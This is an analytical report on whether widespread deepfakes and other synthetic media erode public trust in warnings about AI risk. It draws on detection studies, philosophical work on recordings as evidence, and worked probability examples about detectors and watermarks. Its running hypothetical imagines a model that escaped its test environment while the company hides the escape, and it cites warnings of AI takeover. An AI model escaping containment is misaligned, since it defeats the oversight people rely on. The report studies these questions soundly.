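# How Pervasive Synthetic Media Changes Public Trust in Warnings About AI Risk

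## Synthetic media, AI warnings and the claim that links them

Synthetic media is images, audio, video or text that AI has made or altered. Its most notorious form is the deepfake, audio or video that depicts a real person saying or doing something they did not. Tools for making synthetic media became cheap and popular in the early 2020s. Over the same period, scientists, AI companies and their employees have publicly warned that AI may do serious harm. A common worry is that people surrounded by fakes may stop believing what they see and hear, and may then dismiss these warnings too.

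The 2026 US elections produced deepfakes as well as synthetic media that doesn't meet that definition. Josephine Walker (2026), in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, describes an advertisement by Ken Paxton, a Senate nominee in Texas, in which an AI-generated copy of his opponent James Talarico delivers some of Talarico's most controversial statements. Most of the content came from real remarks, but the campaign changed some of the wording and removed some of the context, and Talarico never recorded the performance, which makes the advertisement a deepfake, though a mild one. The cartoonish AI clips for Spencer Pratt, who ran for mayor of Los Angeles, are synthetic media but not deepfakes, because they worked as memes and hardly anyone would mistake them for real footage.

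### How common and how convincing fakes were in 2026

Nobody has a good overall count of synthetic media. Most figures come from software that guesses whether AI made something, so they include the software's mistakes and depend heavily on what somebody chose to test. The most careful count covers only text. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reports that 10% of a random sample of 10,000 English-language webpages from July 2026 showed significant signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. The share has risen since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

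The share appears to be higher on social media. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports that a tool called AI Vision scanned 43 million posts and has flagged over 18% of them as AI since mid-July, and 42% of those on LinkedIn. GPTZero, which makes the tool, sells AI detection and gains from a high number. In CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026), Hany Farid, a leading expert on deepfakes, estimates that half of widely viewed online content is fake. This is a judgement, not a measurement, and "fake" need not mean made by AI. His estimate could still be compatible with Pew's 10%, because a few fakes that millions watch would make up far more of what people see than of what exists.

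Companies have done little to slow the supply of synthetic media. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reran their spring disinformation tests on six AI image generators in October and found real safety improvements at only one company.

The best recent test of how well people distinguish real from AI-generated video is in *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026). An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched muted five-second clips of a single person speaking and judged whether each was real or fake. They identified 52.6% of the new AI-generated clips as fake, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two other collections, and correctly recognised 76.0% of the real clips.

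The paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", goes a little too far. Viewers called 52.6% of the fakes fake, but they also called 24.0% of the real clips fake. Both rates matter, because a viewer who answered "real" every time would be right about every real clip and wrong about every fake. With equal numbers of each, these viewers would be about 64% correct, compared with 50% for guessing, so on average they retained some ability to tell the two apart. Detection varied greatly by generator. Viewers caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 but only 25.2% of those that LTX 2.3, an open-source model, had animated from a still frame. That is practically the rate at which they called real footage fake, so they could not distinguish these clips from real ones. The generators date from July 2025 to March 2026, and newer ones may well be harder to detect.

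Shykula and colleagues scored existing deepfake detectors by the probability that a detector would rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so guessing would score 50%. The best detector scored 69.7%. Retraining one detector on newer fakes improved its results considerably for some generators but hardly at all for others.

An earlier, smaller test points the same way. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 people without professional experience in AI or video judged 36 silent clips, half of them real, with 60% accuracy overall and 64% on the real clips. They called about 57% of the AI clips and 36% of the real clips "AI", so roughly 47% of all answers were "AI", slightly below the true share of 50%. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that viewers tend to assume a clip is synthetic. Natural scenery was the only type of real footage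 that viewers called "AI" more often than "real", and only by a small margin (about 52% of answers).

As with video, AI-generated still images and voices have become harder to recognise. According to Das's *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, US adults recognised pictures from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but those from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which listeners took cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases.

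### What an AI-risk warning is

An AI-risk warning is a public statement that AI may cause serious harm, made by an expert, an AI company, an employee or an official body. Many such warnings appeared in 2026.

Geoffrey Hinton, an academic at the University of Toronto and a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, warned at the Hinton Lectures in November that superintelligence is closer than expected and that we do not know how to keep it under control (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). The main lecturer that week, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, warned more bluntly of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Christiano had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so listeners who regard him as an independent scientist would need to reconsider.

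Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, warned of existential risks to humanity in its stock-market listing document in September, according to a Guardian report that Wells links to. Companies must list in such documents what might go wrong for investors, which affects how one reads the warning.

In July, staff of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) of a real risk that AI development accelerates "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. The statement had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later had 1,171.

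The outside evaluator is METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems and assesses their risks. Its warning was measured. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

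No video or audio clip serves as proof in any of these cases. The public has to rely on testimony, which means taking a speaker's word that something is so. For example, METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic let the evaluators see confidential data, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Readers therefore have to take METR's word for its finding. Many people will have learned of it through news stories like Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), and so took a reporter's word for what METR said.

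### The worry as five claims

The worry that fakes undermine such warnings sounds like a single idea. It is really a chain of five:

1. Fakes are common, and people know it.
2. This makes people doubt authentic material too.
3. Politicians profit from the doubt.
4. The doubt spreads from recordings to what experts and companies say.
5. People therefore believe AI-risk warnings less.

Experts have defended several of these claims. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Walker that constant vigilance is tiring and leads people to assume that content is fake until proven otherwise, which is claim 2. Nate Persily of Stanford made claim 3 in the same article, saying the main harm is that bad actors can dismiss something real as another deepfake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend. He also thinks AI speeds up Americans' loss of faith in "elite institutions" as guides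 to what is true, which is close to claim 4. None of the experts in the article extends these claims to warnings about AI.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. Fakes could become common, for example, without making people doubt everything. People know that counterfeit banknotes circulate, but they still accept banknotes and look harder at suspicious ones. Knowing about fakes could likewise make people more sceptical only of dubious clips. A fake that nobody notices also gives its viewers no reason for doubt, so doubt must come largely from other sources, such as news stories, labels, warnings, or learning afterwards that one was fooled.

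Even if people doubt authentic recordings, politicians benefit only if voters who could still change their opinion of them doubt the recording that hurts them. A voter who distrusts video in general may distrust the politician's denial even more.

Even if the denials work, it does not follow that anyone doubts Hinton. A deepfake casts doubt on whether a person said something, but has no direct bearing on whether what they said is true. People can confirm that someone said something by checking a university's website or several newspapers, and doubt about clips might even send them back to identifiable sources. For the doubt to spread to experts, people would have to generalise from "this recording may be fake" to something like "everyone is lying to me". Some may well do so, but that is a psychological claim and needs its own evidence.

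People could trust experts and AI companies less in general and still believe AI-risk warnings as much as before, since the same speakers also give reassurances. METR's review, for example, contained both a warning and a reassurance. A reader who stopped trusting METR would lose a reason to think the threshold had been crossed and a reason to think catastrophic risk was low, so the effect on their fear of AI is unclear. Opinion polls can show how many people think AI is dangerous, but a poll alone cannot show whether fakes influenced their views.

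A chain of claims like this is less likely to be true than it seems. Someone who accepts the first claim as certain and gives each of the four later claims an illustrative 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Low belief in warnings would not confirm the chain, because warnings could lose credibility for reasons unrelated to fakes, such as suspicion of company hype.

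Fakes might also have the opposite effect, because each one shows something AI can do. To accept a warning about AI risk, people have to believe that machines have, or will soon have, abilities that sound like science fiction. Someone who has just mistaken a cloned voice for their sister's has first-hand evidence that at least one such ability is real. Kreps comes closest to this idea when she tells Walker that right and left agree on one thing, "that they don't trust AI", but she was talking about a taste for authenticity in campaign ads, not about catastrophe.

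How much a fake supports a warning must depend on the warning. A cloned voice is strong evidence for a warning about fraud, but very weak evidence about whether AI will soon automate AI research, which concerned the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*. A feed full of silly cartoon clips may lead people to see AI as a toy. If synthetic media both strengthens and weakens belief in warnings, the effects could cancel out, so a study that found no overall change in belief would not prove that fakes have no effect.

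### How a survey experiment works

Much of the evidence on these claims comes from survey experiments. Researchers recruit participants, usually online, and randomly assign them to groups. The control group sees something neutral or unaltered, each treatment group sees the thing under study, and then everyone answers the same questions. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in age, politics, gullibility and everything else, so a difference in their answers that is too big to be luck must come from what they saw. If a poll found that people who see many deepfakes trust the news less, researchers could not tell from that alone whether deepfakes caused the distrust or distrustful people spend their time where deepfakes circulate.

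For the third experiment in *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) recruited 400 Americans and kept 365 after quality checks. Participants watched an educational video about viruses in one of four versions: the original recording, one with a deepfaked face, one with a synthetic voice, or one with both. They then rated how accurate, authentic and believable it was on seven-point scales. The researchers preregistered the study, filing their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance so that they could not change them to fit the results. Flaws in the deepfakes lowered the video's credibility but left what people learned from it largely unchanged. The experiment used 2023 tools, so it is more useful as a model for study design than as evidence about today's deepfakes.

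Different studies use different scales, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people's answers scatter around the average, and the effect is the treatment group's average minus the control group's, divided by the SD. If the control group rates a true report at 5.0 out of 7 on average, the treatment group rates it at 4.75, and the SD is 1.25, the effect is −0.25 / 1.25 = −0.2 SD. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the treatment group then believes the report about as much as someone at the 42nd percentile of the control group. A small study is likely to miss such a modest shift. With about 90 people per group, as in the experiment on the virus video, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is nearly ±0.3 SD. To detect a true effect of 0.2 SD four times out of five, a study needs about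 400 people per group.

In nearly all of these experiments, the control group has also been seeing fakes for years. The experiments therefore measure how one more fake, or one more warning about fakes, affects people a few minutes later. If years of exposure have already lowered everyone's trust, comparing the two groups will not show it.

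## What a recording proves when fakes are common

Survey experiments can measure how much people believe a recording, but not how much they should, which philosophers have debated since 2020. The answer affects how to interpret the experiments, because if fakes have made recordings weaker evidence, some loss of trust is reasonable.

A hypothetical video helps test their answers. An anonymous account posts forty seconds of phone footage in which the head of an AI company tells a staff meeting that a model has escaped its test environment and that they must not tell anyone outside the company. The company replies that the footage is a deepfake. Unlike Hinton's or METR's warnings, this one so far rests entirely on a recording.

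### Rini: recordings keep speakers honest

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, gives the bleakest answer. Her argument begins with testimony, which people rely on because nobody has time to check everything. She thinks this is reasonable partly because speakers who vouch for something are expected to mean it and to know what they are talking about. Those who keep failing to meet either expectation get a reputation as liars or idiots, and fear of that reputation gives even less honest people a reason to meet both.

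Her next premise is that recordings help to enforce these rules. Sometimes a recording exposes a false statement after the fact, which she calls acute correction. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, and his aides vouched for him, until he had to hand over a tape from June 1972 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. He resigned within weeks. In 2018 a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, of sexually harassing her during an interview. After he denied it, she released the audio from her phone. Fukuda then said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, because he heard it only through his own body, and he soon left office.

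Rini gives more importance to what she calls passive regulation, in which people describe events more carefully because they know somebody may have recorded them. After Donald Trump fired FBI director James Comey in 2017, Comey said it was because he had refused to help suppress an investigation. Trump hinted on Twitter that he might have tapes of their conversations, then admitted a month later that he had none. Many observers took this as support for Comey, who knew about Nixon's tapes and so had good reason to expect a recording might turn up.

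This premise has the least support. Rini suspects that people misreport events much less often than they did before recording became widespread, but she has no measurements, and Nixon lied about a conversation even though his own recording system had taped it. She also limits the claim to public events, since most people do not expect anyone to record them at home.

A recording can settle a dispute between witnesses only if it is more than another witness's account. Rini takes this premise from the philosophy of photography. In a Berlin gallery she saw an 1857 painting of a Sicilian temple she had once visited, and something about it looked wrong. A photograph later showed her that the painter had chosen an impossible viewing angle. The painting, like a verbal report, was only as reliable as the painter was honest and skilled, whereas the photograph gave her something close to seeing the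 temple again. She argues that video and audio have had the same kind of authority.

Deepfakes take that authority away, and can do so without fooling anyone. Rini imagines a tape emerging late in the 2020 campaign on which Trump seems to collude with Russian intelligence, while Trump insists that it is fake. Rini, who is no admirer of Trump, says she would have serious doubts about the tape. She calls this a backstop crisis, in which people can reasonably contest a recording that should settle the matter. After a few of these, everyone starts to wonder whether the next recording is real. Something similar had already happened in Gabon. After a stroke had kept President Ali Bongo out of sight for months, his opponents claimed that a new video of him was machine-generated. It now seems unlikely that it was, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup.

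If recordings become just one more kind of testimony, they can no longer correct testimony. Speakers who know they can dismiss any recording have less reason to be careful, so "we may have little reason to trust the testimony of strangers". With the leaked video, the company can now deny what it could hardly have denied in 2010, and the chief executive had less reason to worry about being recorded on a phone when speaking.

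Rini calls her own claims about consequences "speculative and somewhat vague", and she was looking five or ten years ahead, to roughly 2025–2030. The technology she anticipated has arrived, as the 2026 tests of viewers and detectors show. It is still a conjecture that people will speak less carefully when recordings are contested.

Even if all of this is right, it affects some AI-risk warnings more than others. A recording could never have shown that Hinton was wrong about superintelligence, and METR's finding about Anthropic rests on confidential data. Such speakers are careful because of their reputation with colleagues who can check their work, not because of recordings, so they lose little when people trust recordings less. Reports of particular events, like the escape in the leaked video, would become harder to check, and so would the company's reassurances about them.

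Rini considers the objection that fake video should be no different from faked photographs, which people have known about for a century. Arthur Conan Doyle vouched for photographs of fairies in 1920, Stalin's retouchers removed comrades who had fallen from favor, and Photoshop put similar tools on ordinary computers, yet people still take each other's word. Two of her four replies are fairly weak. One is that moving pictures grip people more than stills do, and the other is that machine learning will let propagandists flood the public with conflicting clips, as they already do with text.

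Her other two replies are better. One is that a forger can now answer a challenge quickly. When a reporter accused Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, of grabbing her arm in 2016, the campaign said that no camera had caught it. Journalists then found two videos from different angles, which were devastating because nobody thought anyone could have faked both overnight. The other reply is that people have long been able to check photographs against video. In 2019 a picture seemed to show Joe Biden with his wife's finger in his mouth, and a journalist who suspected it was doctored looked for the video. Photographs could lose some of their authority without disaster because of this better evidence, but there is nothing comparable to check video against.

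### Fallis: how much a video informs

Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, argues that deepfakes reduce the information that videos carry, in a technical sense of "information" from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A video carries information to the extent that it is more likely to exist if the event it shows happened than if it did not. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, explains the idea with Fallis's comparison to harmless king snakes, some of which have nearly the same bands as the venomous coral snake. Bands are a reliable sign of venom where only coral snakes have them, but they become less reliable as the number of banded king snakes grows.

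One can put a number on this with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(video exists | event happened) / P(video exists | event did not happen)

The odds one should give the event after seeing the video are the odds one gave it beforehand multiplied by this ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a hidden escape at the AI company a 1% chance, and thinks that if it had happened there would be a 30% chance of footage like the leaked video coming out. When convincing fakes were expensive, the chance of such footage appearing without an escape might have been 0.1%. The ratio is then 300, and the video raises the probability of an escape from 1% to 75%. If cheap tools raise the chance of a convincing fake to 3%, the ratio falls to 10, and the same video raises the probability to only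 9%.

The change here was entirely in the denominator of the ratio, the rate at which false items look convincing. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) makes this point about scientific results that AI has made to look convincing, and the same algebra applies to recordings. Genuine items nearly always look convincing, so the value of looking convincing depends almost entirely on how often false ones do. As that rate approaches the rate for genuine items, the ratio approaches 1 and looking convincing stops being evidence. Sharper pictures don't help. Many similar items add much less than they seem to, because items from the same generator tend to be wrong together. This has happened in the Lewandowski case. Two videos from independent cameras would multiply the ratio, but two from an unknown uploader might both come from one forger.

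How much a video proves also depends on what it shows. Harris compares a video of a politician uttering a slur with one of a politician uttering a platitude. The two are equally easy to fake, but hardly anyone would bother to fake the platitude, so that video remains good evidence. The kind of fakes in circulation matters too. In 2019 a security firm that Rini cites counted about 15,000 deepfakes online, but 96% were pornographic, and those do little to weaken a recording of a speech as evidence.

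Harris argues that how much fakes reduce a recording's value as evidence depends on their propensity to exist in a given environment. His test case is a genuine video of a politician using a slur. No fake of this kind exists, but the opposition was about to make one and dropped the plan when the real video surfaced. Viewers who believe the video are right, but they could very easily have been fooled, so counting existing fakes is not enough. The mere possibility of a fake is too strict a standard, because people could always have lied, forged or staged something, and nobody concludes that testimony is worthless. The likelihood ratio already measures roughly what Harris proposes, because its denominator is a probability and not a count.

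Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, also draw on a theory of animal signals. They grant that deepfakes may make false positives more likely but think the threat might still be negligible. One reason to take this view seriously is that a weak signal can still be worth acting on. A hawk that attacks a coral snake may die, while a hawk that leaves a harmless king snake alone only misses a meal, so hawks do well to avoid both even where most banded snakes are harmless. Similarly, if the leaked video gives a regulator reason to think there is a 9% chance that an AI model escaped and the company hid it, that would not justify a fine, but it is ample reason to ask for the test logs.

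### Did recordings ever speak for themselves?

The loss Fallis describes is a matter of degree, but Rini's argument requires recordings to have become a different kind of evidence. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, denies that this has happened. He compares recordings to thermometers, which people can read without trusting anyone in particular, but which are reliable only if many people have designed, calibrated and maintained them properly. Following the philosopher Dominic Lopes, he argues that people kept trusting news photographs after cameras went digital because newsrooms regard manipulation as unprofessional and punish it. On his account, the reliability of recordings has always depended on a social practice with rules. Deepfakes are another way of breaking those rules, which people were already doing by cutting videos misleadingly, changing their speed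 or posting them out of context.

He supports this with a history of faking that is much richer than the usual anecdotes. In 1869 William Mumler's photographs of "spirits" led a New York newspaper to ask, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Two years later, just after the Paris Commune fell, Eugène Appert sold pictures of the revolutionary government's atrocities, which he had made by photographing actors and pasting the revolutionaries' heads onto them. Film-makers used toy boats to fake naval battles of the Spanish-American War. "Everybody 'fakes'," the editor of a photography magazine remarked in 1898. Newspaper photographers then built a professional identity around not faking, modeled on the one reporters had built a little earlier. Manipulation became less common after the 1930s.

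Habgood-Coote concludes that anyone who thinks deepfakes destroy video's value as evidence must also give up on the whole photographic record. That seems too quick. Practices get better and worse, so one can think that newspaper photographs deserved little trust in 1898 but more in 1975. His history even lends Rini some support. She accepts that people might learn to manage without the backstop but worries about the harm done in the meantime, and newspaper photography took decades to earn its reputation. His remark that most deepfakes are "superbly janky" was fair about the 2022 fakes of Zelensky and Putin but is now badly out of date.

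His strongest point against Rini, made in a footnote, is that she assumes testimony needs support from something other than testimony. But different sources can check each other, as when a second employee, a safety log and an outside tester all provide evidence about the same incident. If people have always relied on such checks, then having to treat video as just another form of testimony is a loss but not a catastrophe.

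The philosopher Keith Raymond Harris argues that a video's value as evidence depends mainly on its source. In *Video on demand*, Harris (2021) argues that viewers may rightly be unmoved by very realistic footage from a dubious source, and may find even weak footage compelling if it comes from someone they trust. In *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, he develops the idea through an old puzzle about a man who wakes in a locked room full of television screens. The man can check whether the screens agree with each other, but not whether any of them matches the world outside. Agreement among videos is also of limited use to the rest of us, because one person can now generate many consistent versions of the same false event. René Descartes had a similar worry about his own senses and wanted God to guarantee them. Harris says trusted sources can play that role for video. In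 1969, much of the world knew that a man had walked on the Moon because broadcasters it trusted had shown it.

Harris acknowledges that people can distrust real recordings and trust fake ones. Some people decided that the Moon landing footage was made in a studio, and others fall for crude fakes from sources they like. Someone may also take over a trusted channel, as in July 2020, when hackers promoted a bitcoin scam from the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and more than 100 other prominent users. Harris answers that taking over such a channel is harder than making a deepfake, and that its owners can make it harder still.

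Habgood-Coote notes that, from Rini's point of view, defending video by appealing to its source concedes her point, because a video that is only as trustworthy as its source has the status of testimony. Harris would reply that video always had that status, since people could always stage a scene or hire a lookalike.

The leaked video shows that each is right about different recordings. Harris and Habgood-Coote accurately describe what viewers of the evening news depend on, and deepfakes change little there as long as the newsroom does its job. But nobody with a reputation to lose has handled the leaked video. In 2010 it would have been strong evidence anyway, because hardly anyone could have faked it. The difficulty of forgery made anonymous footage trustworthy, as professional rules do for broadcasts. Now that forgery is easy, the people who lose most are those nobody had reason to trust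 in advance, such as bystanders and whistleblowers. Rini gives the example of smartphone videos of police brutality against Black Americans, which let people confront a public that would not have taken their word.

### A clip that passes a detector

Software that looks for signs of AI generation might seem to restore what anonymous footage has lost. How much it restores depends on how many fakes are around. If a clip has passed a detector, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it is genuine is

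P(genuine) = (1−π)(1−f) / [(1−π)(1−f) + π(1−s)]

where π is the share of fakes among clips of this kind, s is the share of fakes that the detector catches, and f is its false-alarm rate, the share of genuine clips that it wrongly flags. The top line counts the genuine clips that pass, and the bottom line counts everything that passes.

Suppose a detector catches 70% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips (s = 0.7, f = 0.05). If half of 1,000 clips are fake, 475 of the 500 genuine clips pass, and so do 150 of the 500 fakes. A clip that passes is therefore genuine with probability 475/625, or 0.76. If only 5% of the clips are fake, that probability rises to 0.98. If 80% are fake, it falls to 0.44, so a clip that passes is more likely fake than genuine.

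Passing this detector multiplies the odds that a clip is genuine by the detector's likelihood ratio, which is 0.95/0.3, or about 3.2, whatever π is. The resulting odds still depend on the starting odds. In the example of the leaked video, where cheap tools left a 9% chance that the footage was genuine, a clean result would raise the chance to about 24%.

The detector in this example is much better than those researchers had in 2026. On the measure Shykula and colleagues used, a yes-or-no tool with its error rates would score 82.5%, while the best detector they tested scored 69.7%. If the best tested detector's scores for real and fake clips follow bell curves of equal width, it would catch only about 18% of fakes at a 5% false alarm rate. A pass would then multiply the odds that a clip is real by less than 1.2, which is very little.

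| Share of fakes (π) | Genuine, if it passes the example detector | Genuine, if it passes a detector that catches 18% | Genuine, though the example detector flags it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

As the last column shows, when fakes are rare, more than half of the clips that the example detector flags are genuine, because a small error rate on many real clips produces more flags than a high success rate on a few fakes. A politician or company in trouble could try to discredit real footage by running it through several detectors until one flags it as fake.

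The same formula applies to human judgment. At the rates the volunteers in that test achieved, a viewer saying a clip looks real multiplies the odds that it is real by about 1.6, and by barely more than 1 for clips from the generator whose fakes were hardest to spot.

A viewer cannot observe π and has to guess it, so a false denial can work by changing that guess. The denial itself is poor evidence, since a company would call the clip fake whether its boss really said the words or a forger had framed it. But it reminds people how common fakes are, or how common they think fakes are. Suppose that 5% of clips like the leaked one are fake, and that the example detector has passed it. A viewer who knows the true share should be 98% sure that the clip is genuine. One who believes that half of such clips are fake should be only 76% sure, and one who believes that 80% are fake should think it probably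 a forgery. All three reason correctly from what they believe, and the person who benefits from the denial did not have to make any fakes. Only experiments can show whether real audiences respond to denials this way.

People can easily get π wrong by using a figure for the wrong kind of clip. Farid's estimate that half of widely viewed online content is fake may be about right for somebody's feed but far too high for footage that a national broadcaster has checked. Harris's view fits the formula best if a trusted source is treated as one whose clips have a low π. Knowing the source may then change the answer far more than any detector can. The formula also strengthens the worry that, if π rises for anonymous clips, people will apply the higher figure to checked ones and doubt reports that are as reliable as ever.

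### Signatures and watermarks

Cameras and AI tools can mark a file when they create it, as an alternative to looking for traces of forgery afterwards. This mark, called a provenance signal, is a signature or watermark that shows where the file came from. The two main kinds have opposite effects on unmarked clips.

C2PA, an industry standard, lets a camera or editing program attach a signed record of a file's origin and later changes. The program computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone alters the file afterwards, the fingerprint no longer matches. SynthID, Google's watermark, adds an imperceptible pattern to AI-generated images that a tool can later detect. A C2PA signature can therefore help show that a recording is real or label one as AI-made, while SynthID only identifies the output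 of generators that use it.

Neither a signed record nor a watermark shows that what a clip depicts is true. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk and Karahalios, 2026) makes this point about signed records, which help people check where a file came from but don't establish that its content is accurate. Someone can point a signing camera at a screen that is playing a fake and get a valid signature. Both signals are also fragile, since a screenshot leaves the signed record behind and editing can damage a watermark. People who run an open-source generator on their own computers can leave the watermark out.

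A signature makes a recording easier to trust, because a forger would have to steal a key or fool a camera, but viewers then have more reason to doubt genuine recordings without one. If 90% of the genuine clips in the earlier example of 1,000 clips, 50 of them fake, are signed and none of the fakes are, the unsigned clips consist of 95 genuine ones and 50 fakes. The share of fakes among unsigned clips rises from 5% to 34%. An unsigned clip that passes the example detector is now genuine with probability 0.86, down from 0.98, even though the number of fakes hasn't changed. If only half of the genuine clips are signed, the probability is still 0.97, so the drop becomes serious only when nearly everyone signs. Watermarks have the opposite effect, because each fake that a viewer can recognise by its mark slightly lowers the share of fakes among unmarked clips.

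In 2026 the world was some way from either situation. LeeYouk and Karahalios describe several laws and platform policies on labeling synthetic media. The EU's AI Act requires machine-readable marks on synthetic output and disclosure of deepfakes, and a California law requires certain AI providers to embed hidden disclosures. Meta puts "AI info" labels on posts, partly based on technical signals, LinkedIn displays C2PA records where a file has them, and TikTok and YouTube require uploaders to disclose realistic AI content. But LeeYouk and Karahalios also report an audit in which Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded files with standard AI-provenance signals to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Only 61% received a label, and the platforms commonly stripped the signals after upload. Platforms had labeled 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in the audit's sample of high-risk topics.

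A missing label is thus weak evidence that a clip is real. If platforms label a third of fakes and no genuine clips, and half of all clips are fake, an unlabelled clip that passes the example detector is genuine with probability 0.83, up from 0.76 without labelling. That estimate is probably generous, since experts will have missed the best fakes. The audit covered files made by AI, so it doesn't show how many genuine recordings carried a signature, which is the figure that matters for the leaked video.

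Labels on AI images can also mislead people about which claims are true. LeeYouk and Karahalios cite an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues in which labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images, as intended. But participants also became more willing to believe false claims that came with human-made pictures, and more sceptical of true claims that came with labelled AI images. They seem to have judged the claims by how the pictures were made. In LeeYouk and Karahalios's own small study, 15 viewers judged posts about the conflict between the US and Iran. Approving of a creator's disclosure did not consistently lead them to trust what the image showed, which is closer to how people ought to use such information.

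The employee who filmed the staff meeting has a good reason not to sign the video, since a record of the device and time could help the company identify them. Whistleblowers' videos are therefore likely to remain unsigned, no matter how many cameras can sign. The employee would do better to take the phone and the original file to a newspaper or regulator, which could examine both, talk to others who were in the room, and publish under its own name without naming the employee.

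## Does seeing fakes make people doubt everything?

The second claim in the chain is that fakes make people doubt authentic material too. Researchers have tested this in several studies by showing people deepfakes, AI videos or false headlines and measuring what they believed. The results seem to conflict, largely because the studies measured different kinds of doubt.

### Four kinds of doubt

Blanket distrust means believing both true and false material less. Discernment is how much more a person believes true items than false ones, and it can hold steady or improve while belief in everything falls. Uncertainty is not knowing what to believe, and surveys can measure it only if they offer an answer such as "I don't know". Distrust of news outlets is a general attitude to the organisations that publish news, and a person can hold it and still judge individual headlines as well as before.

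A hypothetical reader judges 200 headlines, half of them true. At first she believes 70 of the 100 true headlines and 30 of the 100 false ones. After months of seeing fakes, she believes 60 of the true ones and 20 of the false ones. She has become more sceptical of both, but she still judges 140 of the 200 correctly, because she wrongly rejects 10 more true headlines and wrongly believes 10 fewer false ones.

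Signal detection theory, which psychologists took over from radar research, gives separate numbers for her ability and her readiness to believe. Sultan (2023) applied it to 346,225 judgements of news. The theory assumes that each headline strikes her as more or less plausible, that true headlines seem more plausible on average, that both kinds scatter around their averages in bell curves of equal width, and that she believes whatever lies above some threshold. Then

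d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where H is the share of true headlines she believes, F is the share of false ones she believes, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and someone who guesses scores 0. Bias, c, is the distance of her threshold from the midpoint between the averages. A positive c means that she leans towards disbelief.

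At first z(H) is 0.524 and z(F) is −0.524, so d′ is 1.05 and c is 0. Later z(H) is 0.253 and z(F) is −0.842, so d′ is 1.10 and c is 0.29. She believes less than before, but her discernment has barely changed. Two other readers, who start with the same values but change differently, show the difference between belief and discernment more clearly.

| Reader | True headlines believed, of 100 | False headlines believed, of 100 | d′ | c |
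|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70 | 30 | 1.05 | 0 |
| Blanket distrust | 60 | 20 | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| Better discernment | 70 | 20 | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Doubts only true news | 60 | 30 | 0.78 | 0.14 |

An experiment has to test both true and false headlines to identify blanket distrust. Lower belief in false headlines could also mean that people have become better at telling true from false, and lower belief in true headlines could reflect the more serious problem of doubting them while still believing false ones.

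How much blanket distrust reduces accuracy depends on the mix of true and false headlines the reader sees. If the two are equally common, her accuracy stays the same. If 95% of headlines are true, it falls from 70% to 61%. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best threshold in this model is the one at which c × d′ equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of false to true headlines. Her new threshold would suit someone for whom about 58% of headlines are false. Few people get news that is false that often, though some anonymous video feeds may be.

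### Belief as the default

The way people treat messages when they aren't thinking about fakes is a starting point for the experiments. In *When to believe lies*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine sets out an influential account called truth-default theory. According to the theory, people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, and until then they usually don't consider that it might be a lie. Levine thinks this serves people well, since most communication is honest and nobody could assess every statement they hear.

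Levine built truth-default theory to explain hundreds of experiments in which people tried to tell lies from truths. They were right 54% of the time on average, barely better than guessing, and they believed more often than they doubted, even when the researchers had warned them to expect lies. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine recalls that even the most suspicious group leaned towards belief in his first such experiment, published with Steven McCornack in 1990.

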